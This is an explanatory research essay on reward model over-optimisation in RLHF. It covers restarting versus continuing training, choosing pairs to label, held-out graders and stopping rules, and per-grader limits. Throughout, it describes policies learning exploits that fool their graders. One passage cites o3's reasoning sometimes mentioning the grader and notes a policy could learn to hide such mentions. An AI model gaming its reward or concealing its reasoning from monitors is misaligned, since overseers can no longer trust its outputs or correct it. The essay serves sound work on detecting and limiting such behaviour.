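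Combining several reward models helped more when the models were larger. At 160 million parameters, taking the average or the lowest of their scores nearly matched training one model on all the comparisons. Both sizes are tiny by current standards, so the ranking of these options may not hold for modern graders. Like other experiments with a gold grader, this one can't show whether repeated rounds correct a bias that human labellers share.

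### Restarting or continuing

The policies that continued from the previous round's final weights over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the original weights, with reward models trained on the same kind of data, improved every time.

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of diversity in the policy's responses. Even if a new grader penalises an exploit, training can't reinforce responses without it until the policy produces some. If 95% of responses contain the exploit, 56% of groups of 16 responses include at least one that doesn't, but this falls to under 2% of groups if 99.9% of responses contain it.

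The intermediate option starts each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final weights. Results improved steadily on average, especially with the larger reward model, but the seeds that had over-optimised most severely did not recover. The researchers suggest that, with more rounds, this option might match restarting.

These results provide little evidence about the extra gain of 1.9 that the formula predicts. The formula adds up the distances from each round, which assumes that each round continues from the last. If the policy restarts and the coefficients stay the same, every round follows the same curve and later rounds gain nothing. The restarted policies improved because their graders improved, whereas the formula holds grader quality fixed.

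The continued policies are closer to the formula's assumptions, but they trained for the full 6,000 steps in every round instead of keeping each round short. The formula predicts that both gains and losses add up across rounds. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, a round that runs to 64 nats loses 0.3 standard deviations, and four such rounds lose 1.3. A fair test would stop each round well before its peak.

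For the same reason, the study doesn't rule out continuing from a checkpoint that a stopping rule has chosen. None of the continued policies started from one, and Wolf and colleagues stress the importance of early stopping for any method that doesn't restart. Until someone tests this, restarting has better support. It repeats some training but removes habits that the new grader might miss. A developer who can't restart should continue from the chosen checkpoint, not the last one, and check early in the round that the old exploits are becoming less common.

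### Choosing what to label

A new reward model learns about an exploit only from pairs in which one response has it and the other doesn't. Suppose that 95% of the late policy's responses end with a needless assurance, compared with 10% of the original policy's. If both responses come from the late policy, only 9.5% of pairs will have the assurance in just one response, compared with 86% if one response comes from each policy. Pairing late responses with early ones therefore gives labellers many more chances to reject the exploit. Wolf and colleagues, however, drew both responses from the same policy.

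The checkpoints that a stopping rule discards are useful for collecting new labels, because they contain the exploits in their most developed form. The developer should also withhold some of these labels from the training grader and use them to update the held-out grader, which may otherwise be out of date when the next round starts.

Collecting human labels is the slowest part of each round, and Shi and colleagues update the reward model without them. After training the policy, they pair each new response with one from the previous policy and train the reward model to prefer the new one. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 23.1% for their starting policy to 38.4% after the first stage of policy training, and to 54.1% after a reward model update and a second stage. Three rounds of DPO reached 47.2%, and SimPO, the strongest baseline on this measure, reached 47.9%.

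The method depends on the new policy being better, which is uncertain when a run has ended in over-optimisation. If the new responses contain an exploit, the automatic labels train the grader to prefer it. Shi and colleagues filter out pairs in which the current grader scores the new response lower by at least a set margin, but an exploit raises that score, so pairs that contain one pass the filter. The method is therefore safer when an outside judge has already confirmed that the policy improved.

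At some point, another round stops being worthwhile. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues discuss stable reward models, which would stay the same if retrained on responses from the policy they produced. They point out that the usual proof of convergence to such a model doesn't apply, because a small change in the reward can change the best policy a lot. A developer can still check whether the old and new graders rank the same recent responses alike. If they do, more labels of the same kind will probably change little, though both graders may share the labellers' biases.

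### Adding the held-out signal to the reward

When a held-out grader detects an exploit that the training grader missed, developers may be tempted to add the held-out grader's score to the reward. The general argument for doing this is that a system usually does better on a task if it trains on that task directly, as LawrenceC writes in the comments on his 2022 Alignment Forum post about how rewards shape what an agent pursues.

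The earlier calculation, in which two graders share half of their error variance, shows what the developer gains and loses. The table compares selecting responses by the training grader alone with selecting equally strictly by the average of the two graders' scores.

| | Selected by the training grader | Selected by the average |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the training grader's score | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Rise in the second grader's score | 1.5 | 1.9 |
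| Rise in true quality | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Using both graders raises quality slightly, because their separate errors partly cancel. But it also removes the gap between their scores, which was the developer's evidence of exploitation. Both scores now overstate the improvement by 0.8, and their agreement makes the whole gain look real.

Adding the second grader can still be right if the developer has a third signal to hold out. The conservative ensembles of Coste and colleagues, for example, prevented over-optimisation in some settings. It is a mistake to train on the last independent signal and then keep using it to choose checkpoints.

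The same choice applies to the policy's written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues could use o3's reasoning as evidence of reward-seeking because it sometimes mentioned the grader. If a training grader penalised such mentions, the policy could learn to omit them without changing its behaviour. Developers who want to monitor the reasoning therefore have a good reason to keep it out of the grader's input.

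### How much a stopping rule selects

A signal kept out of the reward can still have some influence. LawrenceC argues that developers will tend to stop when a second proxy is high, so the process still selects for the sum of the two proxies. A commenter replied that this is very different from training on the sum, because no gradient flows from the stopping criterion to the policy. Developers can only use the criterion to choose among policies that training has already produced.

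The commenter also counted the selection in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so choosing one of $m$ options conveys at most $\log_2 m$ bits. Choosing the best of 12 training runs conveys less than four. The same count works for other uses of a held-out signal:

| Use of the signal | Choices | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of 12 finished runs | 1 | 3.6 bits |
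| Choose one of 20 checkpoints | 1 | 4.3 bits |
| Choose one of 20 checkpoints in each of 50 runs | 50 | 216 bits |
| Choose the best of 16 responses to each of 1,000 prompts | 1,000 | 4,000 bits |

The last row represents training on the signal. It probably understates the difference, since reinforcement learning uses all 16 scores, not just which response scored best. Even in this row, training on the signal involves a thousand times as many choices as using it once to pick a checkpoint. LawrenceC is right that a stopping rule selects on its criterion, but this selection is far weaker than the selection in training. It becomes stronger when the developer redesigns each run in response to the last.

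However, a choice that uses few bits can still be a bad one. The bit count limits how far the rule can favour errors specific to the held-out grader, but not errors that both graders share, because training has spent the whole run finding responses that exploit the shared errors. In the earlier hypothetical run, choosing among five checkpoints used only 2.3 bits, but the held-out grader shared two thirds of the training grader's error, and the rule selected step 400, when most of the improvement had been lost.

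Training a held-out grader also leaves fewer labels for the training grader. Given a fixed number of labels, researchers could use a gold grader to test whether it is better to train one grader on all of them or to split them between a training grader and a held-out grader used to decide when to stop. The answer would probably depend on how many labels there are, because doubling a small dataset should help the training grader more than doubling a large one.

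### A separate limit for each grader

When the reward combines several graders, one may have become misleading while another is still improving the policy, and stopping ends training on both. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, instead limit each reward model's score separately. Their method adjusts the weight of each reward model during training to keep the policy from optimising beyond these limits, which they call proxy points.

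A simple rule raises a grader's weight when its average score is below the limit and lowers it when the score is above. Suppose the limit is 0.70 and each adjustment is twice the difference between the score and the limit. At a score of 0.60, the weight rises by 0.20. At 0.75, it falls by 0.10. If the score stays too high, the weight eventually becomes negative and training pushes the score back down. Meanwhile, the policy can keep improving on the other graders.

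The limits have to come from some measurement of true quality. Moskovitz and colleagues train several policies, record each reward model's score and periodically measure true quality. They then fit a surface that predicts quality from the scores and use the scores at its highest point as the limits. This takes several full training runs, so they also propose a faster approach.

The first approach needs many more measurements of quality as the number of graders grows. A quadratic surface has six coefficients for two graders and 66 for ten, and fitting it takes at least one measurement per coefficient. The fit also has to be good near the surface's peak, which requires some of the policies to have over-optimised already.

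The limits may not carry over to a different training method either. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the proxy score was higher at the same gold score, so a limit taken from runs without the penalty could stop a penalised policy before it reaches its best quality. Retraining a grader also changes its scores, so a developer who combines this method with repeated rounds of retraining would have to find new limits after each round.
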